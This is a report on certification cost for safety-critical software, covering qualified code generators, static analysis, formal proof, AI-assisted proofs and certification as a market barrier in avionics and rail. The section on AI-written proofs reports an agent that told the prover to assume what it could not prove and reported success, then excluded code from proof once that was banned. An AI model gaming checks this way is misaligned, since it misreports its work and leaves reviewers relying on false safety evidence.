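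Engineers can run the diagram on an ordinary computer, using test cases from the high-level requirements, before the flight computer is ready. But the code generator reproduces any mistakes in the diagram. If an engineer draws "and" instead of "or" between the ground signals, the code will contain the same error, so tests based on requirements remain essential.

RTCA's *Model-Based Development and Verification Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-331, is the aviation guidance on models. It separates specification models, which express high-level requirements, from design models, which contain the low-level requirements and the architecture. The spoiler diagram is a design model because a programmer could write code directly from it. No model may be both, and the developer must also write requirements outside the model. These rules prevent a team from drawing a diagram and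 checking it only against itself.

### Which checks disappear

Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* (2023) goes through the objectives one by one. Although it is a vendor's handbook, it is specific about what Ansys' tools cannot do.

| Work | With a qualified generator |
|---|---|
| Reviewing source code against the low-level requirements, architecture and coding standards | Not needed for generated code |
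| Separate low-level tests | Mostly not needed, if tests from the high-level requirements exercise the whole model |
| Measuring structural coverage of the code | Replaced by coverage of the model, under stated conditions |
| Analysing memory use and worst-case timing | Still needed |
| Testing on the flight computer | Still needed |
| Checking machine code added by the compiler (level A) | Still needed, on a representative sample |
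| Reviewing the high-level requirements | Still needed |
| Writing model standards, reviewing models and checking simulations | New |
| Assembling tool qualification data | New |

Qualifying the code generator covers six of the nine objectives for the output of coding and integration. Those six are only 8 per cent of the 71 objectives at level A, but they include reviewing every line of code against the design.

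Model coverage shows which parts of the diagram the tests have exercised. In one of Ansys' examples, no test reset an integrator, a block that adds up a value over time. The reset was correct, but nobody had written a high-level requirement that changing the speed-control mode should trigger it, so the engineers had to add one. Model coverage can therefore expose gaps in the requirements as well as in the tests.

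A developer who wants certification credit for simulation must also show that the simulation cases, procedures and results are correct. Simulation cannot show that the software is compatible with the flight computer or that its partitions remain isolated from one another.

### Qualifying the generator

DO-330, the companion document on tools, sets five tool qualification levels based on the harm a tool's errors could do, with level 1 the strictest. A code generator can insert a fault into the flight software, whereas a test tool can only miss one. Ansys qualifies its code generator at level 1, its model coverage tool at level 4 and its tools for running tests at level 5.

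According to Wölfl and colleagues, a code generator has to meet the same objectives as the software it produces. A vendor can spread the cost of meeting them over many customers. But authorities grant credit for the generator only within a particular project, so each customer has to claim it again and use the generator only in ways the evidence covers.

Developers may also use an unqualified generator, provided they verify the code as if a programmer had written it. In *Efficient Development of Airborne Software with SCADE Suite*, a white paper from Esterel Technologies, Camus and Dion (2003) estimate that an unqualified generator saves 15 per cent of the cost if the low-level requirements stay the same and 20 per cent if some change. They put the saving from a qualified generator at 50 per cent. On their figures, most of the saving from a qualified generator comes from the checks that developers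 can drop rather than from writing the code faster.

### A limit on the saving

Speeding up one activity cannot save more effort than that activity takes, a point usually credited to the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If an activity takes a share s of the total effort and a tool removes a fraction r of that share, the total saving is s × r. For example, if coding and unit testing take 40 per cent of the effort and a code generator removes three quarters of that, the total effort falls by 0.40 × 0.75, or 30 per cent. A generator that eliminated all the coding and unit testing effort would save 40 per cent.

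The shares are illustrative. Some code, such as the software that controls the hardware, still needs a programmer. If the tool generates 70 per cent of the program and effort is proportional to size, the saving falls to 21 per cent. Licences, training and qualification work that cost 5 per cent of the original budget would reduce it to 16 per cent.

A generator that removes three quarters of coding and unit testing would therefore save 50 per cent only if those activities took two thirds of the effort and the tool generated the whole program. Ansys states that verification can take up to 80 per cent of the budget for high-integrity software, but that share includes reviews of requirements and tests on the flight computer, which the generator does not remove.

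### Savings that vendors and customers report

Camus and Dion report that Airbus measured a 50 per cent cut in development cost compared with manual coding, and that changes took a third to a quarter of the time. Airbus made those measurements with its own code generator, SCADE's predecessor. Camus and Dion state that SCADE's generator has shown the same efficiency, but give no separate measurements for it. Wölfl and colleagues later cited Camus and Dion's white paper for the faster changes and attributed them to SCADE.

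The white paper reports that SCADE generated 70 per cent of the code for a secondary flight control computer on the Airbus A340-500, and that nobody found a coding error in the generated part. It also reports that SCADE generated 90 per cent of the code for two Eurocopter helicopter autopilots certified at level A, halving the development time compared with manual coding of "an equivalent system". Camus and Dion do not identify that system or say how many hours it took to develop.

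The vendor's baseline also looks high. It is 16 person-years for 10,000 lines of level B software, or about 2.9 hours a line at 152 hours a month, whereas Rockwell Collins's range for level B was 0.4 to 1.0 hours a line. Halving the effort would save about 1.5 hours a line on the vendor's baseline and at most half an hour on Rockwell Collins's range, so a buyer who trusted the vendor could overestimate the return by a factor of three or more.

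Crane, whose 787 brake software had needed a rewrite to make it verifiable, adopted SCADE in 2010. A software lead at Crane and a director at Ansys wrote about the change in Aerospace Manufacturing and Design (October 2013), and *Safe Landing* (2013) gave the same account in the vendor's own magazine, ANSYS Advantage. Before the change, Crane's engineers often discovered problems only when the software ran in a test laboratory, after hundreds of hours of development. The first article describes the later savings in cost and time as significant, but its only figure is a two-week turnaround for a scaled-down customer demonstration. A demonstration needs no certification evidence, so the figure does not show how SCADE affected the cost of approval.

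MathWorks' *Design Times at Honeywell Cut by 60%* concerns a flight control system that the FAA certified in 1998. Despite the title, the text gives a five-to-one improvement, which would be an 80 per cent cut. A Honeywell engineer also says that work that used to take a week or more took half a day, a cut of at least 90 per cent. These figures probably describe different tasks, and only the smallest is likely to be close to the effect on a whole project.

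MathWorks' *Flight Code Generation for Aerospace Systems* claims that companies have saved 40 per cent per line of code, though a generator can lower the cost per line just by writing longer code. The COCOMO II model is more cautious. Its best rating for software tools of all kinds lowers estimated effort by 22 per cent compared with average tools. Harpia gave itself that rating partly because of its code generator.

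### The NH90 helicopter's data software

Wölfl and colleagues' study of the NH90 gives more detailed cost figures than the vendors do. Four of the researchers worked at the University of Passau and two at Airbus Helicopters. Airbus wanted to replace the software that stores data such as waypoints. The NH90 had 45 software variants for customers in 14 countries, and each variant could need a different set of data.

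Two senior developers estimated that the original handwritten component took 18 person-months of programming, 2.5 for a preliminary design with traceability, and about six for tests. The paper's abstract states that qualification (the approval process) accounts for most development effort, but by these estimates it took 8.5 of 26.5 person-months, or 32 per cent. The 18 person-months include time when the requirements kept changing, so they may overstate the programming effort.

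The researchers judged that buying a qualified generator or qualifying their own would cost too much, so they built an unqualified one that produced code, tests and traceability links from a single model. Developers could then submit these for approval as if people had written them.

| Task | Handwritten component, hours | Generated component, hours |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 4,160 | 4,848 |
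| Adding one type of data | 8 | 2 |
| Making a smaller version to save memory | 320 | 80 |
| Adding linked navigation data | 1,432 | 504 |

The first version took 688 hours (17 per cent) more with the generator than without it. The generator saves six hours on each new type of data, so recovering the extra time would take about 115 additions, and developers had made only 30. A single change as large as the navigation data would save 928 hours, enough to recover all of it. A generator is therefore worth the extra time for a product that will need several large changes, but not for one that will stay much the same.

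The figures for the generated component are estimates from the people who built it, and they predate its approval at level C. The navigation figure is also uncertain. The developers estimated 12 person-months for the handwritten version, or 1,920 hours at the rate the paper uses elsewhere. That would make the saving 74 per cent instead of 65.

One developer recalled few changes to fix bugs, but 18 years of maintenance records list 474 problem reports and 97 requests for new or changed functions for the component's specialised code. A code generator could prevent some of those problems, although the counts do not separate coding mistakes from faulty requirements.

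### Objections

Generating code moves the risk of error into requirements and models. A qualified generator would have faithfully translated the faulty MCAS specification. The risk is greater when one model produces both code and tests, as on the NH90, because an error in the model can produce wrong code and a test that expects the wrong result. Somebody has to check the tests against requirements that exist outside the model. Carmakers face the same issue. *Testing auto generated code for safety critical systems*, by the testing-tool vendor LDRA, quotes ISO 26262's annex on model-based development about issues that cause systematic faults. The standard also requires evidence that source code generated from a model matches its design.

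Models may be as hard to review as code. A diagram with a dozen blocks is easier to read than the equivalent program, but one with thousands of blocks across many nested levels may not be. Ansys recommends measuring the complexity of models and reviewing them against complexity rules, which suggests that size is a problem. Models do have the advantage that reviewers can run them before any flight code exists. An experiment could test whether this advantage matters by planting the same faults in a model and in handwritten code, then counting the faults reviewers found in each.

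Dependence on a vendor can last for decades, because the law requires an aircraft manufacturer to be able to maintain its software throughout the aircraft's life. The NH90 researchers chose open-source tools with very long support partly for that reason. A company that loses its code generator could edit the generated code by hand, but it would have to do the reviews and low-level tests it had skipped.

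Small firms spread the same fixed costs over fewer lines of code. If licences, training and qualification work cost the equivalent of 5,000 hours, Harpia would need roughly 10,000 lines to break even, because a 30 per cent saving on its 1.6 hours a line is about half an hour. A 5,000-line sensor program would recover less than half of the spending.

### Code and documents written by AI

AI assistants, like unqualified generators, raise the question of who checks their output. Ansys included an assistant called Engineering Copilot in the 2025 R2 release of its embedded software tools, according to Ansys' *Embedded Software*. DO-330 defines a tool as a program used to develop, test or analyse other programs or their documentation, which is broad enough to cover such assistants. The standard requires a tool to be qualified when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody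 verifies its output.

A team may therefore let AI draft code, test cases, traceability links or plans if people carry out all the usual checks, but this saves only drafting effort. Camus and Dion's 15 to 20 per cent saving for an unqualified code generator is a rough guide for code alone, though AI can also draft documents that a code generator cannot. If an engineer needs three hours to write a test case and a colleague needs one hour to review it, an AI draft could cut the total from four hours to little more than one. If the draft is plausible but unreliable and takes 2.5 hours to check, the saving falls to 1.5 hours.

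Dropping the checks on generated code would require qualifying the tool that generates it, which is much harder for a language model than for SCADE. SCADE's developers can specify what code each kind of block should produce and test the generator against that specification. A language model accepts almost any request in ordinary language and may answer the same request differently each time, so nobody can write an equally complete specification for it. Qualification is more realistic for a narrow AI tool that only checks something, such as whether every requirement has a test, because its errors could miss a fault but not introduce one.

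Using the same AI system to write both the code and the tests can also compromise independence, because the same misreading of a requirement may appear in both. Certification guidance does not accept tests derived from the code instead of the requirements.

An AI system could also draft a SCADE model, which the qualified generator would then translate into code. The generator's qualification covers any valid model regardless of its author, so engineers would review the model and test it against the requirements but would not have to read the code.

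## Static analysis and formal proof

A code generator removes the checks between a design and its code, but testers can still try only a tiny share of the inputs a program might receive. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a rig running a million tests a second would need about 585,000 years to try them all. Static analysis and formal proof examine a program without running it and can cover every input. They can therefore replace some tests, which saves money if the analysis takes less work than the tests it replaces.

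### Ruling out a class of errors

A static analyser reads the code and works out which values each variable could hold. Suppose the spoiler software calculates wheel speed by dividing distance by elapsed time. If the analyser finds that the time could be anything from 0 to 50 milliseconds, it warns of a possible division by zero. Once the programmer adds a check that skips the division when the time is 0, the range becomes 1 to 50 and the warning disappears.

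An analyser is sound if it never misses an error of the kind it looks for. Many commercial tools are unsound because they search for suspicious patterns, which is useful but cannot prove that the code they pass is free of errors. The drawback of soundness is false alarms. If x lies between 0 and 10, then x − x is always 0, but an analyser that tracks only ranges puts it between −10 and 10. It would then warn that 1/(x − x + 5) might divide by zero, although the divisor is always 5. Engineers have to examine every warning, so a sound analyser saves money only if it raises few false alarms.

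Patrick Cousot's group at the École normale supérieure in Paris designed the analyser Astrée for flight control software. In 2003 it checked 132,000 lines of C from the Airbus A340's primary flight control software in 80 minutes on an ordinary PC, with no false alarms. Airbus then used it on the A380 before its first flight in 2005. Astrée can prove that software is free of run-time errors, such as overflows and reads beyond the end of an array, but not that it behaves correctly, for example by raising the spoilers at the right moment.

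Bounded model checking, a related technique, unrolls a program to a fixed number of steps and uses a solver to search for an input that breaks a stated property (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, *ESBMC*, 2026). It finds shallow faults quickly but needs further techniques to rule out deeper ones. *ESBMC* surveys a tool whose development Cordeiro leads and reports that Lockheed Martin has used the tool.

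### Proving that code meets its requirement

A proof can also show that a function computes the right result. In SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language, the programmer writes a contract stating what must be true before and after each function runs. For the spoiler function, the contract would require the output to be true exactly when the crew has armed the spoilers and at least one ground signal is present. A tool turns the code and contract into logical formulas, called proof obligations, and solvers try to prove each one. If the programmer typed "and" instead of "or", the proof would fail, and the solver could return a counterexample with the spoilers armed and only one signal present.

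DO-333, the 2011 formal methods supplement to DO-178C, sets the terms on which aviation authorities accept such evidence. It lets developers use analysis or proof in place of many reviews and low-level tests, provided that the method is sound and they justify every assumption. A team that runs no low-level tests on a function cannot measure structural coverage from them. It must show instead that:

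- the proof covers each requirement for all inputs;
- the requirements define what the function does in every case;
- the code contains no unintended data flows and nothing that the requirements don't call for.

A proof about source code does not cover the compiler, so the team must also show that the property still holds in the machine code. The team still has to run some tests on the flight computer, because a proof relies on a model of the hardware.

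### Airbus, the C-130J and a naval helicopter system

Before DO-333 existed, Airbus used formal proof instead of unit tests for part of the A380's level A software. Its engineers wrote the low-level requirements of C functions as contracts and proved the code against them with Caveat, a tool from France's atomic energy commission. The authorities accepted the proofs as an alternative method under DO-178B. The approach should save the most when code changes, because engineers can rerun a proof but have to revise and review test cases, though the saving is less well documented than the acceptance of the proofs.

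The best-known claim of savings concerns the mission computers of the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft. In the mid-1990s, engineers from Lockheed and Praxis, the British company that sold SPARK, reported that the tests required by the FAA had found a tenth of the usual number of errors. They also reported four times the productivity of comparable programmes and half the development cost of typical non-critical software.

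Both cost claims can be true only if the comparable programmes cost about twice as much as non-critical software, a ratio near the bottom of the published range for strict integrity levels. People usually repeat the claims without identifying either baseline. Lockheed also adopted a more precise method of writing requirements, so SPARK may account for only part of the improvement.

Praxis later published a more useful comparison based on SHOLIS, its system that advises the crew of a British naval ship whether a helicopter can safely land. The company wrote the specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and proved about 150 of its properties, then discharged about 9,000 proof obligations for the SPARK code. It also tested the software and recorded where it found each fault.

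| Activity | Share of project effort | Share of faults found | Faults found relative to effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the specification | 2.5% | 16% | 6.4 |
| System validation tests | 9.5% | 21.5% | 2.3 |
| Proofs about the code | 4.5% | 5.25% | 1.2 |
| Unit tests | 25% | 15.75% | 0.6 |

Proofs about the specification found more than ten times as many faults per unit of effort as unit tests did. Part of that advantage comes from timing, since the earlier proofs found faults that later activities would otherwise have found. Praxis had an interest in the result, and this was one project with a strong formal methods team. Even so, the records suggest that replacing unit tests with code proofs could have saved much effort, because the code proofs took less than a fifth as much.

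### What seL4 cost

*Proof Statistics*, published by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, gives the kernel's size in 2009 as 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The kernel's formal proof was about 200,000 lines long and covered 7,500 lines of the C, leaving out the assembly and the code that starts the kernel.

Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* describes a proof in two stages. The team first proved that a detailed design behaved only as an abstract specification allowed, then proved that the C code behaved only as the design allowed. The prover checked every step. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs before serious verification began, and the verification found another 144.

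Published costs for seL4 range from $230 to $700 a line because they cover different work. Two further sources are *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016), a blog post by one of the kernel's developers, and *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014), by staff of General Dynamics and the research group.

| Dollars a line | What the figure covers | Source |
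|---|---|---|
| 700 | All 25 person-years, including tools, libraries and models the team never used | Klein |
| Under 350 | The 12 person-years spent on the kernel's own proof | Klein |
| About 230 | An estimate for the same team doing similar work again in 8 to 10 person-years | Klein |
| Under 400 | Design, code and proof, without one-off tools and libraries | microkerneldude |
| 362 + 78 | The correctness proof, plus later proofs about security | Potts and colleagues |

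The sources also differ on what the 25 person-years cover. Klein attributes them all to verification, while Trustworthy Systems also includes design, documentation and programming. Klein's figures imply about $240,000 a person-year, so the estimate of $230 a line matches the low end of his range. At that rate, ten person-years would cost about $280 a line.

Supporters compare these figures with Green Hills's $1,000 a line, often quoted for the Common Criteria grade EAL6. That estimate covers designing, writing, validating, evaluating and certifying its kernel, while Klein's $350 covers only verification. Klein concedes that the comparison is "not entirely fair", but argues that verification is the most expensive part of certification and that a proof of the code gives more assurance than EAL6 requires. A developer seeking a certificate would still need to add the cost of programming, documents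 and evaluators to Klein's figure.

The unverified Pistachio kernel is a better baseline, since a university team built it in similar circumstances a few years earlier. It cost a third to a half as much as seL4, or roughly $130 to $200 a line if seL4 cost $400. By this comparison, a complete correctness proof multiplies cost by two to three, although Pistachio's cost leaves out later work to find bugs and its developers experimented less with the design.

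However, the proof took 12 person-years for 8,700 lines, or about 2.5 hours a line at 152 hours a month. Harpia's whole fly-by-wire project took 1.6 hours a line, including every DO-178C document and test. Kernel code is harder to prove than control laws, but a proof this laborious would have raised the cost of a typical level A project, as formal methods did in LOCK, where they added 58 per cent to the cost of the security-critical software.

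### What the proof assumes

Potts and colleagues divide the assumptions behind any proof into three kinds: that the mathematical model matches the real system, that the stated properties are the ones people want, and that the proof tool works correctly. Under the first kind, the 2009 proof of seL4 assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and cache-management instructions were correct. It covered only a single-core ARM processor. Researchers later extended it to the machine code for one family of ARM processors, which removed the assumption about the compiler.

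In practice, more trouble comes from properties that are stated wrongly or left out. A proof would have confirmed that MCAS met its faulty specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a smaller example from security software written in SPARK, where an AI agent swapped two fields while deriving encryption keys. Every proof obligation passed because no contract stated the order of the fields, and the initial connection seemed to work. The mistake came to light when the first encrypted message failed in a test against an independent program.

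Assessors still have to examine the specification, the hardware model and every assumption. Klein argues that they could reuse the model of the C language across many certifications, which would make the examination cheaper over time. Under DO-333, each applicant also has to convince the certification authority that its method is suitable, and few certification staff are likely to be experts in formal proof.

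### Large programs and later changes

The blog post reports that proof effort grows roughly with the square of program size. At that rate, if 8,700 lines took 12 person-years, Harpia's 170,000 lines would take about 4,600, compared with the 148 that Harpia spent in total. That growth rate is probably too pessimistic for most software. Klein points out that the parts of a small kernel depend on one another unusually closely, so more modular code should be easier to prove piece by piece. Even so, he did not consider proof feasible at the time for systems of millions of lines.

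Better languages may reduce proof effort. The seL4 researchers wrote two file systems in Cogent, a language whose compiler produces C code along with a proof that it matches the source. They completed the proofs for only two functions of one system, totaling 500 lines of Cogent. The proofs took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. By the square rule, though, pieces of code this small should take less effort per line in any language, so the figures don't show how much Cogent itself contributed.

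The most practical way to handle large systems has been to prove a small amount of code and isolate the rest. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how Boeing engineers rebuilt the mission computer of an unmanned helicopter, the Little Bird, on top of seL4. In 2013, professional attackers could crash the original version or divert it. During a February 2017 flight of the rebuilt version, they had full control of the camera's software but could not affect the aircraft's safe operation. The kernel's developers claim that such systems can now cost less than traditional testing, but the article gives no costs for the Little Bird. The method works only for properties that isolation can enforce.

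Changes to a program can invalidate its proofs. Rerunning the proofs immediately shows what a change broke, more reliably than testing does, but until recently experts had to repair broken proofs by hand.

### Proofs written by AI

Language models have sharply reduced the labour of writing proofs since 2025. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a model can make repeated attempts without putting the result at risk. Certification rules require a tool to be qualified only when nobody verifies its output, so a team could qualify the checker and leave the model unqualified.

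In *VeruSAGE-Bench*, Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) deleted the human proofs from 849 tasks drawn from eight Rust systems, including an operating system and a storage system, and asked models to write new ones. About half the original proofs used helper lemmas (smaller results that break a proof into steps), and the researchers also tested those tasks with the lemmas removed. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to prove theorems from seL4. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) gave six general models one attempt at each of 100 theorems.

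| Study | Task | Proved | Average cost of a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | 849 tasks, helper lemmas supplied | 94% | $13.65 |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | 460 tasks, helper lemmas removed | 87% | $52 |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | Hardest project, helper lemmas removed | 41% | $96 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 660 seL4 theorems | 52% | Not stated; runs on local computers |
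| *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* | 100 theorems, one attempt each | 0–12% | Not stated |

The best earlier success rate on seL4 was 27 per cent, from GPT-4 on a different selection of theorems. The success rates in the table are not comparable, because the tasks, tools and number of attempts differ. In every study, people had already written the statement to prove.

Organising a whole program is harder than meeting its individual specifications. *Vero* (2026) tested agents on writing both code and proofs for 43 multi-file projects. The strongest agent met over 80 per cent of individual specifications but failed to find the shared properties that a whole project depends on.

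With expert direction, AI agents can now prove properties of an entire kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used them on xv6, a teaching operating system of 6,657 lines that runs on several cores. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus rented computers. It uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. The proof covers the compiled program, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct. It shows that the system never produces a wrong result, but not that it always produces a result, and it does not rule out information leaks between programs.

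The subscription cost about 45 cents a line, excluding the two researchers' time. If both worked eight hours on each of the 102 days, they spent about 1,630 hours, or 0.25 hours a line, including the time to build the underlying framework. That is a tenth of the figure for seL4. Both researchers are specialists who chose the abstractions and typed more than 6,000 instructions. A typical avionics team would probably need longer.

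Updating the proof after code changes also took less work. The researchers updated the proof 26 times for new versions of the kernel, and the median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two instructions. The longest took 12 hours, after a change to what the code was supposed to do.

Philipp, who works for the German security company secunet, reports a larger saving from a weaker comparison. A junior developer had needed about six weeks to write and prove a comparable encryption module, while an agent needed about six hours of Philipp's supervision. He estimates the saving at 20 to 40 times after allowing for review and preparation, and calls the comparison "illustrative only". For most of his 77,700 lines, the proofs show only that run-time errors cannot occur. When the agent could not prove something, it told the prover to assume it and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the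 agent began excluding code from proof. Both practices leave traces, but a reviewer has to look for them.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that AI has cut the cost of producing proofs but "has not, by itself, changed the cost of trusting them". For example, nobody needs to read the 1.3 million lines that agents wrote for the xv6 proof, but its main theorem depends on about 4,600 lines of definitions and the official model of the processor. An assessor would have to understand those definitions to know what the theorem guarantees.

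### Automating the rest of the evidence

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tried to automate more of the certification process through its ARCOS programme. DARPA's page *Automated Rapid Certification of Software* attributes part of the cost of certification to evaluating a component again in every system that uses it. GE Research (2022), which led a $10.5 million ARCOS project, said that recertifying modest code changes can take up to a year and cost up to $5 million. GE had an interest in making the problem look expensive, and the figure does not measure what ARCOS saved.

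ARCOS splits the work into generating evidence, organising it, and building the argument that the software is safe. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes a project on generating evidence by SRI International, Honeywell and the University of Washington. Engineers write requirements in a structured language with an exact meaning. One tool checks the requirements for gaps and contradictions and generates tests with expected results, and another checks whether they guarantee stated safety properties. A database stores the results and records which tool produced each item and from what inputs. The team tried this on the fail-safe module of a small drone, which is far simpler than an airliner's flight controls.

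Vanderbilt ISIS's *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open* announces that anyone can use many of the programme's tools. Automatic records could save much of the clerical work of traceability, but they do not show whether a requirement is right. A company would also still need its certification authority to accept the tools.

### Whether cheaper proofs make certification cheaper

As with code generators, proofs can save no more than the effort of the work they replace. In SHOLIS, unit tests took 25 per cent of the effort. If the same share applied to Harpia's project, unit testing would have taken 0.4 hours a line, and replacing it with proof could have saved at most a quarter of the project's effort. A manual proof at 2.5 hours a line would have taken about six times as much effort as the tests. At the 0.25 hours estimated for xv6, proof would take less effort than testing, but would save only 0.15 hours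 a line, or 9 per cent of the project's effort.

The actual limit could be higher, because proofs can also replace some code reviews and coverage analysis, or lower, because somebody has to write and check formal specifications. The plans, high-level requirements, tests on the flight computer, configuration control and meetings with the authority would all remain. AI may reduce some of that work too, but no proof checker can catch AI's mistakes in those tasks.

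Recertification is a more promising use of proof, because a team repeats so much of its verification after each change. In the earlier example, a release had a fixed cost of $500,000 and the best interval between releases was ten months. If proofs replaced retesting worth 40 per cent of that cost, the best interval would fall to just under eight months. Much of the xv6 saving came from updates that changed the code but not its specification. An avionics company could test whether it would see a similar saving by recording the hours it spends on the same series of changes with and without proofs.

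## Certification cost as a barrier to new suppliers

Much of the certification evidence for a product costs the same to produce whether the company sells ten copies or ten thousand. A new supplier has few sales to spread that cost over, so a rule that applies equally to everyone can still favour large firms and firms that already have approved products.

### Spreading the evidence over sales

An illustrative component might cost $5,000 to make and need $10 million of certification evidence, roughly what a 100,000-line program would cost at the top of Coverity's range.

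| Units sold | Evidence per unit | Lowest price that covers all costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| 100 | $100,000 | $105,000 |

An established supplier that has already paid for its evidence can go lower still. It earns something on every sale above $5,000, so it can cut its price when a competitor appears, and the newcomer cannot count on today's price lasting. Entering the market pays only if

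expected sales × margin > cost of the evidence

Margin is the share of the price left after the cost of making the product. At a margin of 10 per cent, a supplier would need $100 million of expected sales to recover $10 million spent on certification evidence. If it had a one-in-four chance of winning each contract, it would need $400 million of contracts on offer.

### Rockwell Collins and the avionics suppliers

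Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reports that certification costs at Rockwell Collins exceeded product development costs for the first time. It attributes this to the difficulty of getting approval in several countries and the growing integration and connectivity of cockpits.

Kent Statler, who ran the company's commercial systems business, described how the share of spending on certification had grown in *World Needs Seamless Aviation Certification Standards*, an opinion article published by January 2018. He wrote that 75 cents of each dollar spent on a new avionics system used to go to engineering and 25 cents to certification, but that certification now often cost more than development. If engineering spending stayed the same, certification costs at least tripled and the total rose by at least half. The ratio would also change if engineering became cheaper, for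 example because a new cockpit reused existing modules. Statler gave no date for the older ratio and named no product, and he was urging Congress to reform certification.

Statler's main complaint was duplication. After the FAA certified one of the company's integrated systems, approval from five foreign authorities took another seven years, and one of those approvals cost tens of millions of dollars. He saw no safety benefit in the extra work. GAO had already reported in 1992 that duplicated American and European certification work added substantial costs. Plane & Pilot's *More Efficient Certification Process On The Horizon* describes a plan by the FAA and EASA to cut the effort, time and cost of accepting each other's approvals by 20 per cent by 2022. The 737 MAX crashes, which came after Statler's article, gave foreign regulators a reason to keep repeating some of the FAA's work.

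A reader in the forum thread *Expensive certification standards* offered a different explanation, that companies design and build a product before thinking about certification. If so, part of the cost comes from poor planning, which an experienced supplier can avoid more easily than a new one.

High certification costs were a burden to Rockwell Collins, but they also protected it from new suppliers. The company reported spending more than $900 million on research and development in fiscal 2013, about a fifth of its revenue. The $10 million cost of evidence in the example would be about 1 per cent of that budget, but two years' revenue for a company with annual sales of $5 million.

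Reuse widens the cost gap between established and new suppliers. Aircraft makers chose Rockwell Collins's Pro Line Fusion cockpit for 18 types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Rockwell Collins Focuses On Connectivity, Human-Machine Symbiosis*. If the shared evidence for such a cockpit cost $10 million and each aircraft type needed another $2 million, the average cost across 18 types would be about $2.6 million. A competitor supplying only one type would pay $12 million. GE (2014) likewise claimed significantly lower development costs when Boeing chose its computing system for the 777X, because the system built on the one in the 787.

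Avionics suppliers have also merged. United Technologies bought Rockwell Collins in 2018 and combined it with its own aerospace business to form Collins Aerospace. Lynch (2018), in *UTC/Collins Merger To Create 'Super Supplier'*, reported an analyst's estimate that the merged company would supply 40 per cent of the value of the C Series airliner. Certification does not seem to have been the main motive. The trade magazine AAA (2018) reports that aircraft makers were cutting into suppliers' usual margins of 15 to 20 per cent, and that from 2012 Boeing told suppliers to cut costs by about 15 per cent or risk losing business. The head of Rockwell Collins said the merger would help it invest in new products and keep skilled staff.

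### Railway signalling in Europe

The European Commission blocked a merger of the Siemens and Alstom rail businesses in February 2019. Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner, said it would have raised the price of signalling systems (DW, *EU blocks Siemens-Alstom merger*, 2019). According to the Commission's *Case M.8677* (2019), Siemens and Alstom together won 70 to 80 per cent of orders by value in the European Economic Area between 2008 and 2018 for on-board units of the European Train Control System (ETCS), which supervises a train's speed. None of the other five suppliers listed had more than 20 per cent.

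The Commission thought new competitors were unlikely. Developing an on-board unit and keeping up with new versions of the standard take a large investment, and customers want to see a record of completed projects. The unit must also work with the older national systems still on the tracks. Each of those systems usually has one producer, which often controls the module that connects to it, so a new supplier may have to buy the module from a competitor.

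A certified supplier may still struggle to win customers. China Railway Signal & Communication (CRSC) had European certificates for its on-board units but had never bid for a mainline signalling contract in the European Economic Area. Only 18 per cent of the infrastructure managers that responded to the European Commission had been in contact with the company. One customer regarded Asian suppliers as "high risk", and the Belgian infrastructure manager, Infrabel, would hesitate to buy from CRSC for reasons of national security. CRSC would also have needed national approvals, but these would not have removed customers' doubts.

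National approval matters more for interlockings, the systems that prevent conflicting train routes, than for ETCS equipment. The Commission found that adapting an interlocking to a new country and getting it approved took up a larger share of a project's value. On small projects, this cost could prevent a foreign supplier from making a competitive offer. The amounts are redacted in the published decision. However, suppliers can recover the cost over later projects in the same country, and many infrastructure managers let the winning bidder obtain approval after signing the contract.

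Suppliers often bid for and won contracts in countries where they had not worked before, but these suppliers were mostly the same few companies. National approval therefore looks like a manageable cost for an established signalling company but a much larger obstacle for one new to the industry.

Since 2019, the EU Agency for Railways has authorised trains that will run in more than one member state, so manufacturers no longer have to apply separately in each country. National rules still apply to those trains, and national authorities still approve trackside equipment, including interlockings. The change therefore helps new suppliers of on-board units more than new suppliers of interlockings.

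European infrastructure managers are also working on EULYNX, a set of standard interfaces for interlockings. Siemens argued that these standards would let a supplier get its interfaces and general functions accepted once and seek national approval only for what differs between countries. The Commission agreed that EULYNX would lower the cost, although the project was at an early stage.

### What entry costs in Britain

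In the *Signalling market study* (2021) by Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), suppliers said that adapting an interlocking for Britain costs £15 million to £20 million and usually takes three to five years. ORR calculated that a company earning a 10 per cent margin, which is high for a new supplier, would need £200 million of work to recover £20 million.

That is a quarter or less of the £0.8 billion to £0.9 billion that Network Rail, which runs Britain's main railway network, spends on signalling each year. A supplier could recover its costs with even a modest share of this work, but it cannot count on getting one. ORR projected that Siemens and Alstom would receive about 90 per cent of spending on major signalling projects in 2019–2024, up from about 70 per cent in 1999–2004. If other suppliers could compete for only a tenth of all signalling work, a newcomer would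 have to win every contract in that tenth for more than two years to recover its costs.

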